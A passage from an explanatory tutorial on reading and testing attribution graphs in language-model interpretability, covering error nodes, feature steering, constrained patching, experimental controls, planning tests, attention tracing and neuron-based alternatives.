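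The location of an error node is informative even though the node has no meaning of its own. A large error on "Dallas" in an early layer suggests that the transcoder missed something about the city, while a large error on "is" in a late layer suggests that it missed part of how the model chose the next word. Errors on "Fact" may not matter for the Texas route unless they feed a feature on that route.

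How much an error matters also depends on the claim. Suppose a reader of the small graph claims that F1 affects the output through F2. The most error, 0.15, enters at F1. This leaves it unclear what activates F1, but it doesn't undermine the connection from F1 to F2. The error entering at F2 is more relevant because it is an alternative cause of F2's activity. It supplies 20% of F2's input and F1 supplies 50%, so F1 is still the main known cause. If the reader instead claims that the token E leads to the output through F1 and F2, the error at F1 leaves a gap in the claim, because the claim now includes what activates F1.

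The last step is to check whether the node would still be active without the error, using the threshold of the activation function. In the worked example, the "Texas" feature had a total input of 4.0, including 1.0 from error, and a threshold of 1.0. Without the error, the total would be 3.0 and the feature would still be active. But if the total had been 1.5, removing the error would leave 0.5 and the feature would be inactive, so the known inputs would not be enough to explain why the model represented Texas. This calculation covers only error that enters the feature directly, so the reader has to repeat it for the earlier features in the path.

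When error dominates an important step, the same prompt is worth trying with another transcoder set. For Gemma-2-2B, the larger CLT may have a feature for something the default PLTs missed. If a readable feature appears at the same token and feeds the same step, it is a good candidate for what the error node contained. If the error stays large, the reader can still report the rest of the path and the share of that step's input that the graph doesn't explain.

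## How can a proposed circuit be tested?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so a circuit found in the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Readers can test it by steering features in the original model. If "Texas" features help the model produce "Austin", suppressing them should make "Austin" less likely.

Steering doesn't swap the model's MLP layer for the transcoder. In the version that Hanna and Ameisen describe, a program uses the transcoder to find the feature activations z, changes the chosen entries to get z′, and adds the resulting difference to the output of the real MLP layer:

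Δ = W_dec (z′ − z)

Everything the transcoder failed to reproduce therefore stays in the output. In the worked preactivation, the "Texas" feature had an activation of 4.0 and an edge of +1.0 to the logit for "Austin". Setting the feature to zero lowers the logit by 1.0, and setting it to −4.0 lowers it by 2.0. Any effects through later features add to these direct changes.

### Steering in the explorer

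A test of the Texas route has four steps:

1. Write down a prediction, including what should stay the same. For example: "Without 'Texas', the model will still name a state capital, but not Austin."
2. Choose a feature or supernode, and the token position at which to change it.
3. Set the strength. Negative steering suppresses a feature and positive steering amplifies it.
4. Run the model and compare the steered output with the normal one.

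The prediction has to come first because almost any change in the output can look sensible afterwards.

Users can also steer with a feature that isn't in the graph. They click "+ Add Feature", search for one, and pick the position where it is most likely to matter. Lin suggests searching in the later layers.

In the circuit-tracer library, the user writes each change as four numbers: the layer, the position, the feature's index and its new activation. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 at position 3 to 5.0. The last number is an absolute value, so a user who wants to double a feature's activation has to look up the original first. The library returns the new feature activations and logits, so the user can check a circuit's intermediate steps as well as the model's answer.

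### The Dallas tests

When steering came to the explorer, Lin tried it on the chain from Dallas to Texas to capital to Austin.

| Intervention | What the circuit predicts | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppress "capital" | Something about Texas other than its capital | Texas |
| Suppress "Texas" | The capital of some other state | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento | Sacramento |

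Lin wrote that these results don't prove the circuit but are still "pretty strong evidence". How strong they are depends on which other explanations would give the same answers.

When "capital" is suppressed, the model can still produce the state, which supports the idea that it stores the state separately from the request for a capital. But "Texas" may already have been a candidate before the suppression. Hanna and colleagues found that it was already the fourth most likely token, at 4.1%, on a reworded version of the prompt. Anything that made "Austin" less likely would have helped "Texas" move up.

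The answer "Albany" suggests that the model was still selecting a capital but no longer using the right state. It is also evidence that the shortcut from Dallas to Austin isn't enough by itself, because the model would then still have answered "Austin". This holds only if the "Texas" group isn't also part of the shortcut. The circuit doesn't explain why the answer was Albany rather than, say, Denver.

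The California test is the most demanding of the three because the circuit predicts one particular city. The main alternative explanation for a positive result is that the added feature directly promotes the word "Sacramento", without the model looking up a capital. The advice to search the later layers makes this more of a concern, because late features often promote particular tokens. A reader could check by adding the same feature, at the same strength, to "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the feature represents California, the output should be "Los Angeles". If the model outputs "Sacramento" again, the feature probably promotes that word.

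Hanna and colleagues ran a similar swap on Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 at the word "Dallas" and set California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely token at 30.3%. The next most likely was "San", at 11.2%. Many Californian city names start with "San", so the features may have made the model favour Californian cities in general as well as the capital. Their chart gives the reworded prompt and their text gives the standard one, so it isn't certain which wording the figures belong to.

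The original experiments, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, also measured effects inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that suppressing "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" features did the reverse. General damage to the model would probably have weakened both sets of features, so it explains this pattern less well. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't regroup features to fit the results.

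Swapping in features for another place also worked on Haiku, but features for places that weren't US states needed larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

### Why experimenters use negative values

The obvious way to test whether a model needs a feature is to set it to zero, which researchers call ablation. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiplied features by −1 instead, and sometimes by larger negative numbers. Multiplying an activation a by M changes it by (M − 1)a, so negative factors have a larger effect than they may seem to. For the "Texas" feature with an activation of 4.0:

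| Factor | New activation | Change | Size relative to ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| −1 | −4 | −8 | 2 |
| −4 | −16 | −20 | 5 |
| 10 | 40 | +36 | 9 |

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc. They often needed negative values to change the model's answer meaningfully, and they suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "Texas" features carry 60% of the information about the state and the transcoder missed the other 40%. Setting the features to zero leaves that 40%, which may be enough for the model to still answer "Austin". Multiplying the features by −1 turns the 60% into −60%, which more than cancels the remaining 40%.

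In the acronym example, suppressing the group "say _A" (for saying an A as the second letter) hardly affected "DAG" at a factor of −1 but did have an effect at −5. One reason it needed stronger suppression is that the group contained a single feature, whereas "say D_" contained six. A weak effect at one strength therefore doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

A result that appears only at −5 is weaker evidence than one that appears at zero. Features in these transcoders can't have negative activations in a normal run, so no prompt would put the model in that state. A larger change is also more likely to disturb computations that the feature doesn't normally affect. If the experimenter keeps raising the strength until the expected answer appears, the test has had several chances to succeed.

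Strong positive steering has similar problems. Hanna and Ameisen amplified features for saying a particular word and found that steering too hard made models insert the word where it didn't fit, or write nothing else. It is sensible to start at zero, then try −1, and report every strength with its result.

### Constrained patching

Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to several layers, so suppressing one at every layer can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the output of layer 2 and 3 to the output of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may have produced its 3 in response to the 2. If so, removing the 2 also removes the 3, and subtracting 3 at layer 3 removes it a second time.

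To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range should be after the change, and hold them at those values. Later layers run normally and can respond. Attention patterns stay as they were in the original run so, like the graph, the test can't show why the model attended where it did.

Some predictions are almost certain to succeed under constrained patching. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. Suppressing A will weaken B nearly automatically, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights that produced the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues note that they get this result "for free". The real test is whether C and the token's probability also change. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as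 the most important evidence.

The results also depend on where the range ends. In the acronym graph, features for "Analytics" affect "DAG" mainly through later features at layer 13 and beyond. If the range covers them, these later features can't respond, and the "Analytics" features seem less important than they are. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tried different end layers and, for each group, reported the end layer with the largest effect.

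They describe their validation as "very coarse" because they usually steered whole groups, picked the most effective layer, and checked only whether other features and outputs moved in the expected direction. Steering six "Texas" features together can't show that all six matter, or that the label fits each of them. Picking the largest of several effects also makes the typical effect look bigger than it is. Birardi and Paulo's success rates for swapping state capitals were inflated for the same reason.

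A learner can avoid much of this by using the graph to choose the layers before steering, or by reporting the results for every range. A learner using the circuit-tracer library also needs to check which method is running. According to Hanna and colleagues, the default is iterative patching, which recalculates features inside the range as the effects spread. This captures more of a feature's total effect, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that errors can build up as the program repeatedly converts activations into features and back. They consider iterative patching less suitable for checking particular edges.

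### The sum 36 + 59

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main parts. One works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the other estimates the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by multiplying each group of features by −1. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the whole last-digit pathway and left the estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the estimate and left the last-digit pathway mostly intact.

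Suppressing "_6", the features for a number ending in 6, made the model confidently answer 98 instead of 95. With the 6 gone, the model may have added the remaining 9 to itself to get 18, then written the 8 after the 9 from its rough estimate.

Suppressing "_9" should then make the model add 6 to itself and output 92, but it output 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise treating such "numerology" with caution.

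The broader prediction held in both tests, because the last digit changed and the tens digit stayed the same. The detailed explanation held only in the first test. Even that success was weak evidence, since a model that picked a wrong last digit at random would pick 8 one time in nine. Someone who had run only the first test could easily have published the explanation as a finding.

Other interventions on the same sum had less precise effects. Suppressing the lookup features for adding 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the features for a sum ending in 95 spread them more widely.

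### How well do graphs predict the effects of steering?

Case studies can't show how often a graph's predictions fail, because researchers choose which cases to present. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran broader checks of mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely the replacement model's steps match the original model's.

One of these checks produced the Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier, between one feature's influence on another and how much ablating the first changed the second. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each effect. A pair could therefore count as agreement even if the first feature raised the second in the graph but lowered it in the model. The researchers also used constrained patching over three layers, starting with the ablated feature's own, so some of the agreement may come from direct effects that the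 method almost guarantees.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two models more directly. They made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then measured how the activations at each later layer differed from an undisturbed run. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

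These two numbers fit together. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the normalised squared error between them is

2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4

After one layer, the figures are what we would expect if the replacement model got the size of the effect about right but its direction somewhat wrong.

Errors in direction grow gradually over later layers, while errors in size can become what the researchers call "catastrophic". They suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also increases the number the model divides it by, which limits the effect. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

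Larger CLTs have better replacement scores, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects and worse at predicting their size. A graph with fewer errors may therefore be no more reliable for predicting interventions. Per-layer transcoders were broadly similar to CLTs at predicting direction. Their size errors were smaller after one layer, but built up slightly faster in the largest versions.

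Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. This is probably partly because the test in the case studies was easier. Predicting that "Austin" will become less likely requires much less accuracy than predicting how every activation will change ten layers later.

Learners have good reason to test a long path one link at a time. Showing that suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas", and that suppressing "Texas" weakens "say Austin", is better evidence for the path than showing only that suppressing "Dallas" changes the answer. Predicting the direction of an effect is also safer than predicting its size.

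### Controls

A control shows whether a result depends on the chosen features or would have happened anyway. Learners can copy several controls from the published experiments.

For each example with n features of interest, Hanna and Ameisen also steered n random features active at the same position. Setting random features to zero occasionally made the model perform worse, so a small drop in performance after zeroing the features of interest is only weak evidence that they matter.

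The random features should also receive a change of similar size. Multiplying by −4 changes an activation of 4.0 by 20 but an activation of 0.5 by only 2.5, so using the same factor doesn't make the comparison fair. For the Dallas prompt, a reader could pick features that are active on the same word, in similar layers and with similar activations, but are unrelated to Texas. If suppressing those also produces "Albany", the original result is weak evidence about the role of the Texas features.

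Repeating an intervention at other token positions tests whether its effect depends on where it is applied. Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, added a feature for "green", and repeated the intervention at each token in turn. Only steering at the line break had an effect. This is a strong control because the features and strengths stay the same and only the position changes. In the Dallas prompt, steering "Texas" at the word "Fact" could provide a similar control.

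**Unrelated prompts.** If the steering breaks the model, it should also damage answers that don't involve Texas. A simple check would be whether the steered model still answers "big" to 'The opposite of "small" is', a prompt from the set that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop their method. For longer outputs, the reader can check whether the text is still fluent, as Hanna and Ameisen did after suppressing features that help a model rhyme.

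A single success may depend on the wording or the city, so a reader could repeat the test on several prompts of the same kind. They could list ten cities in different states, leave out any that the model gets wrong without steering, and run the same swap on the rest at the same strength and in the same layers. All results count, including failures. Features for "Texas" may differ from prompt to prompt, so the reader also needs a fixed rule for choosing them.

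### Deciding in advance what would count

Hanna and Ameisen show how to turn a vague claim into one that an experiment can reject. They wanted to know whether models plan, in the sense of preparing for a word they haven't reached yet. Earlier studies had often counted it as planning if researchers could predict a later word from the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen instead require an internal representation of the later word that meets two conditions:

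- Forward planning: it causes the model to produce that word later.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas". This representation meets the forward condition if removing it stops the model from producing "Austin". It meets the backward condition only if it also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

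Predicting a model's output from its activations isn't enough to show that those activations cause the output. When models had to introduce an animal into a story, a small trained network could often predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, at least for some models. But replacing those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal made the model switch to that animal less than 10% of the time.

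The main tests used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks in which a short word must agree with a later one.

| Choice | Example | Number of examples | How well models did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is **an** (accountant) | 458 | The 14B model got over 80% of "an" cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a" |
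| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there **is** (1) | 360 | The 8B and 14B models got every "is" case right |
| el / la | A Spanish description of an octopus, then **el** (pulpo) | 411 | No model got more than 60% of "la" cases right |

The researchers used a fixed rule to identify planning features. A feature counted if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten strongest example texts. Amplifying these features helped models that had failed on "an" examples. Setting them to zero where a model had succeeded made "an" less likely. Neither change had much effect on the "a" examples, where the model could succeed by choosing the more common article.

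The "accountant" feature might instead directly increase the probability of "an", with no intermediate step, because the two often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the steering with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the features now hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, as the graphs had suggested.

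Models might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would require no planning. The results for "is" make this less likely, because "is 1 dog left" is a much less plausible unit. The Spanish task didn't support the planning hypothesis. Steering had little effect there, mainly because the rule found few planning features, and the paper reports this as a failure.

The two conditions mattered most for rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and looked for features representing the rhyme at the end of each. They multiplied these by −3 and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their usual value. They found these strengths by manual search rather than fixing them in advance. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition. This is a good result, since even the 14B model rhymed only about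 60% of the time without steering.

For the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each line. If the model had written the steered line to prepare for that rhyme, the rhyme should have been more likely after the steered line than after the original. It was equally likely after both, so there was no strong evidence of backward planning. Steering had changed the middle of the line as well as the end, and without the backward condition, a researcher could have counted the change in the middle as planning.

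## What can these graphs miss even when little error remains?

The replacement and completeness scores count only what comes from error nodes, not anything else that is missing. A graph can score close to 1.0 on both and still lack the step a reader wanted to understand.

### Why the model looked where it did

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which "Sally" naturally completes. In the graph, features for the token "Sally" have direct edges to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. These edges are accurate, but they show only that the name came from earlier in the prompt, not why the model copied from that position instead of from, say, "visiting".

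Researchers already know how small transformers do this kind of copying. An induction head, a type of attention head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" came after the earlier "Aunt". Older methods could show this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may be a step backwards for this prompt.

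The explanation is missing because the local replacement model freezes the attention patterns. The attention from "Aunt" to "Sally" is a constant in the edge weights, and no node in the graph feeds into it. If the graph contained only a path from "Sally" to the output, with no error nodes, both scores would be a perfect 1.0.

A reader can guess what happened in the Aunt Sally example, but this is harder with a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The graph for the answer "B" mainly contains a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct answer. It also contains a direct path from the token "B" and features for saying "B". The graph shows how the model produced the letter, but not how it picked 1945.

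The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They think the model's choice depends on attention to the correct option, but stress that their account involves a lot of conjecture. Alternatively, the model may tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use the tag to attend directly back to the letter.

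Because these graphs freeze attention, they can also make a word look irrelevant even if the model used it. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group", "National" has very little influence on "DAG", but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through its effect on the attention patterns.

Readers can learn something about attention by changing the prompt. They could write "Aunt Sally and Uncle Tom" in the first sentence, then end the second with either "Aunt" or "Uncle". If the answer switches between "Sally" and "Tom", the last word controls which name the model copies. For the history question, they could move 1945 to option C and look for features that move with the date. Those features might mark the correct answer. Constrained patching can't test whether they work by directing attention, because it holds the attention patterns fixed. That test needs an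 experiment that lets the patterns change.

### Tracing attention

Before softmax turns them into weights, a head's attention scores have a fairly simple form. Each score depends on two positions: the one that is attending (the query) and the one it might attend to (the key). If the vectors at both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a_i · b_j · m_ij

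Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the query position, b_j is the activation of feature j at the key position, and m_ij is a number that the head's QK circuit fixes for that pair. (Normalisation rescales the terms, and any part of the vectors that isn't a feature adds more of them.) For the final "Aunt" attending to "Sally", the sum might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Feature at the final "Aunt" | Feature at "Sally" | Contribution to the score |
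| --- | --- | --- |
| "Aunt" | "comes after 'Aunt'" | +5.0 |
| "Aunt" | "first name" | +1.0 |
| "sadness" | "comes after 'Aunt'" | 0 |
| "sadness" | "first name" | +0.5 |
| Total | | 6.5 |

The first row gives the explanation that the ordinary graph lacked. Finding it is much harder in practice, because a hundred active features at each position give 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions. A behaviour may also be spread across several heads, which would make any one head's QK circuit misleading. Ameisen and colleagues suggested that sparse replacements for the attention layers might make the problem easier.

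OpenMOSS's complete replacement models follow this approach. They replace attention as well as the MLP layers. The sparse units that replace attention are called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) features, and they appear as triangles in the explorer's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. According to Lin and colleagues, each triangle has a page of example texts, where hovering over a token shows the feature's attention pattern. The list of top contributors to its attention includes single features and query-key pairs. For a prompt like Aunt Sally's, a reader would look for a triangle that brings "Sally" to the final "Aunt", then check whether its top query-key pair resembles the first row of the table.

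The largest contributors to an attention score don't always explain why one token gets more attention than another, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose "Sally" and "Tom" are the only two candidates, with scores of 6.5 and 4.5, so "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. A feature at the query position that adds 3.0 to both scores doesn't change this split, even though it would rank near the top of the list of contributors for "Sally". Readers who want to know why "Sally" gets more attention than "Tom" should therefore compare the contributors for both names.

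Lorsa features are also learned, so they can have misleading names and may reproduce the original attention imperfectly. So far the explorer offers these graphs for only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. A finding about attention in that model can suggest a hypothesis about Gemma or Haiku, but it doesn't show what their graphs leave out.

### Features that stay inactive

An inactive feature has no node. This keeps graphs small, but it assumes that only active features matter. Sometimes a model gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another. Lindsey and colleagues write that a graph can therefore explain why a model gave one answer, but not why it didn't give another.

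Ameisen and colleagues report that in Haiku, features for known people, and for questions with known answers, suppress a set of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, or makes up an answer, a researcher must find out why the "can't answer" features stayed off. The example below compares a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The numbers are made up, and the "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0.

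| Input to a "can't answer" feature | Michael Jordan | Michael Batkin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The form of the question | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| "Known person" features | −4.0 | 0 |
| Preactivation | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Activation | 0 | 3.0 |
| Node in the graph | No | Yes |

The graph for Jordan has no "can't answer" node, so it can't show the −4.0 edge that kept that feature off. This omission doesn't change the scores, because a correctly inactive feature creates no error.

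Readers can tell from the Batkin prompt which feature to look for. Ameisen and colleagues compared several pairs of prompts about known and unknown names and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. Researchers can then add such a feature to the graph for the known name and see what suppressed it.

A reader can try a simpler version in the explorer by generating a graph for each name, listing the features that appear in only one graph, and steering a promising feature upwards on the other prompt. Matching features by layer and feature number is safer than matching by node identifier, because identifiers include the token position and "Batkin" may take more tokens than "Jordan". A single pair of names will also produce many irrelevant differences, such as features for basketball. Using several famous people from different fields helps to filter these out.

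Comparing prompts is useful for active features too. In a preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar told Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know. One feature in the graph, which seemed to mean that a problem "cannot easily be solved", looked like a cause of the refusal.

| Persona | Question | Is the feature active? | Does the model answer? |
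| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preschool student | Square root of 27 | Yes | No |
| Graduate student | Square root of 27 | Yes | Yes |
| Preschool student | Square root of 25 | No | Yes |

The second row shows that the feature isn't enough to make the model refuse, and the third suggests that the persona isn't enough either. When Kauvar increased the feature's activation on the question about 25, the preschool persona became more likely to refuse. The refusal therefore seems to require both the feature and the persona, which would have been hard to tell from the first graph alone.

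Paired prompts only help if the reader already suspects which difference matters, so relying on them gives up one of the main advantages of attribution graphs, which is that people can explore them without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest instead switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive features come on. But this would miss a feature with two separate suppressors, each strong enough to keep it off alone. For example, if two groups each subtract 4.0 from an input of 3.0, the total is −5.0. Removing either group leaves −1.0, so the feature stays off.

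### One concept, many features

As described in the section on pruning, no feature was active on all twelve of the "during" prompts, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. Features also became more specific as transcoders grew, which is called feature splitting. Each feature may still have a clear meaning, such as one kind of context where "during" comes next, but that meaning may be narrower than the concept the reader is interested in.

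A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. In the Dallas prompt, a transcoder's feature for Texan cities might stay inactive because a separate Dallas feature has absorbed that case. The graph for Dallas would then seem to skip a step that appears in the graph for Houston, even if the language model treats both cities the same way. Repeating the prompt with several cities would expose the inconsistency.

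When a graph shows several features doing what could be one computation, it is often unclear whether the split is in the model or only in the transcoder. For a word that rhymes with "bent", Lindsey and colleagues found features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as features for the rhyme itself. The model might combine several imperfect rules, or the transcoder might have broken one good rule into pieces, and the graph would look the same in both cases.

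Smaller transcoders have more general features, but they capture less of the computation. Grouping features into supernodes restores some generality, but it takes manual work and loses detail. Researchers have proposed Matryoshka variants of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to learn general and specific features together. Lindsey and colleagues list applying this idea to transcoders as a question for future work.

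### Lookup tables or a number helix?

The graph for 36 + 59 relies on lookup-table features, but Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and others that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry.

The helix combines a number's size with its position on several circles. On a circle for last digits, the digits are 36 degrees apart, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The same rule works for every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table needs an entry for each of the 100 ordered pairs, or at least for groups of them.

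A sparse transcoder could replace the helix with a set of separate features, each covering a small part of the circle. Its training objective rewards it for reproducing MLP outputs with few active features, but not for keeping similar numbers close together. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way. The separate features may still produce the right output for every sum, so the error can be small even though the graph no longer shows the helix.

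The helix isn't necessarily the correct account, though. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. They also point out that circles don't describe some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 95. Nikankin and others had studied neurons instead of transcoder features and found a collection of rules of thumb that largely agrees with the graph. The constraint that rules out a general "sum is 5" feature in one step also applies to neurons that sum their inputs, so the lookup step may partly reflect how the model is built.

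A reader of the graph can safely report that a feature for 6 and 9 was active and affected the answer. The stronger claim that the model stores a table of sums would need evidence from many sums, including a check on whether the decoder vectors for neighbouring digits are arranged in a circle.

The same thing happened when Goodfire traced a simpler number task, in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The graph contained useful features, including one active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. It also contained a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. According to Lindsey and colleagues, these findings differed somewhat from those of an earlier study of the same behaviour, probably because sparse transcoders favour features that respond to a narrow range of inputs.

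### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

In the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the example from the first section, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues write that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

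The training objective gives a CLT a reason to skip steps. For each feature, the sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* is

λ · tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is the activation, ‖W‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together, and λ and c are constants. Suppose λ, c and the activations are all 1, and two features in a chain each write a vector of length 1. Their total penalty is 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. A single early feature could write both vectors itself. Its joined decoder has a length of √2, so its penalty is tanh(1.41), or 0.89. The reconstruction is equally good, and the penalty is 42% lower. For a chain of seven, the penalties are 5.33 and 0.99.

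A shortcut works only if the later step reliably follows from the earlier one. If "Denmark" also depends on other words in the prompt, an early Copenhagen feature can't predict it on its own. The calculation therefore shows that training favours shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often a trained CLT uses them.

Ameisen and colleagues train the CLT on a wide range of text and require it to reproduce the output of every layer, not just the model's final answer. They hope this limits the problem, but neither measure guarantees that the CLT follows the same steps as the model. A CLT could use a direct route for Copenhagen and keep a separate Denmark feature for other texts that need one.

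PLTs have the opposite weakness. If a transcoder lacks one feature in a long chain of amplification, the reader can't trace the chain back past that point. A CLT avoids this because its features can connect directly to later layers. It is unclear what these cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues mention that the connections may capture a linear part of each MLP layer, but if so, skip transcoders, which have an explicit linear route, should do better in attribution graphs than they do.

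For Gemma-2-2B, readers can make both kinds of graph for the same prompt. If a Denmark step appears only in the PLT graph, they can suppress the Denmark features in the original model and check whether later Copenhagen features weaken. If so, the step probably matters, and the shorter graph left it out.

### Could neurons be the nodes?

All of these doubts about features come from using a second network. A graph could instead use the model's own neurons, as ADAG does. Arora and colleagues report that in earlier work, also led by Arora, circuits of MLP neurons were about as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. This weakens one of the main reasons for avoiding neurons, although the comparison wasn't with transcoders.

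Neuron graphs still require approximations. Arora and colleagues treat each nonlinearity as a constant multiplier set by the prompt. SiLU, a common activation function, turns an input of 2.0 into 1.76, so the multiplier is 0.88. If an experiment halves the input to 1.0, the graph predicts an output of 0.88, but SiLU gives 0.73. A transcoder feature with JumpReLU doesn't have this problem above its threshold, where the function returns its input unchanged. ADAG also blocks the routes through which features affect attention scores, so neuron graphs would be no better at explaining Aunt Sally.

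The bigger question is whether people can understand the neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that they mostly can, although he had helped establish the opposite view. He now thinks the neurons in an early image model were confusing because of weak tools and flaws in the model's architecture, not superposition.

Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and each side is called a "pole". Cammarata estimated that about 90% of Qwen3-32B's poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

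With a sample of that size, the sampling error is only about four percentage points. The definition of "one main meaning" matters much more. The newsletter thezvi considers the work an important update but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. One neuron in the essay responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata sees one meaning with offshoots, but a stricter reader could count two meanings, a spelling pattern and an idea. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being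 able to guarantee a complete picture.

A neuron in an attribution graph needs a clear role only on that graph's prompt, not a single meaning across all text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested something close to this. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, which covers only when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John. A reader who relied on that description would misread the node on both prompts, even though the neuron's contribution is easy to understand.

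*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also defines a neuron's role by the circuits it takes part in. The paper groups a neuron's uses into modes, and some neurons have several. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A graph with neuron nodes would therefore need to label each neuron by the mode active on the prompt instead of giving it one fixed name.

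Neuron graphs may also need more grouping. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. So a single "Texas" feature might correspond to dozens of neurons that a reader has to group together. These results make neuron graphs a reasonable way to check a transcoder graph. If both graphs for a prompt contain a Texas step, the step is less likely to be an artefact of the transcoder. But the results don't yet show that a beginner would find the neuron graph easier to read.

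### One prompt is not an algorithm

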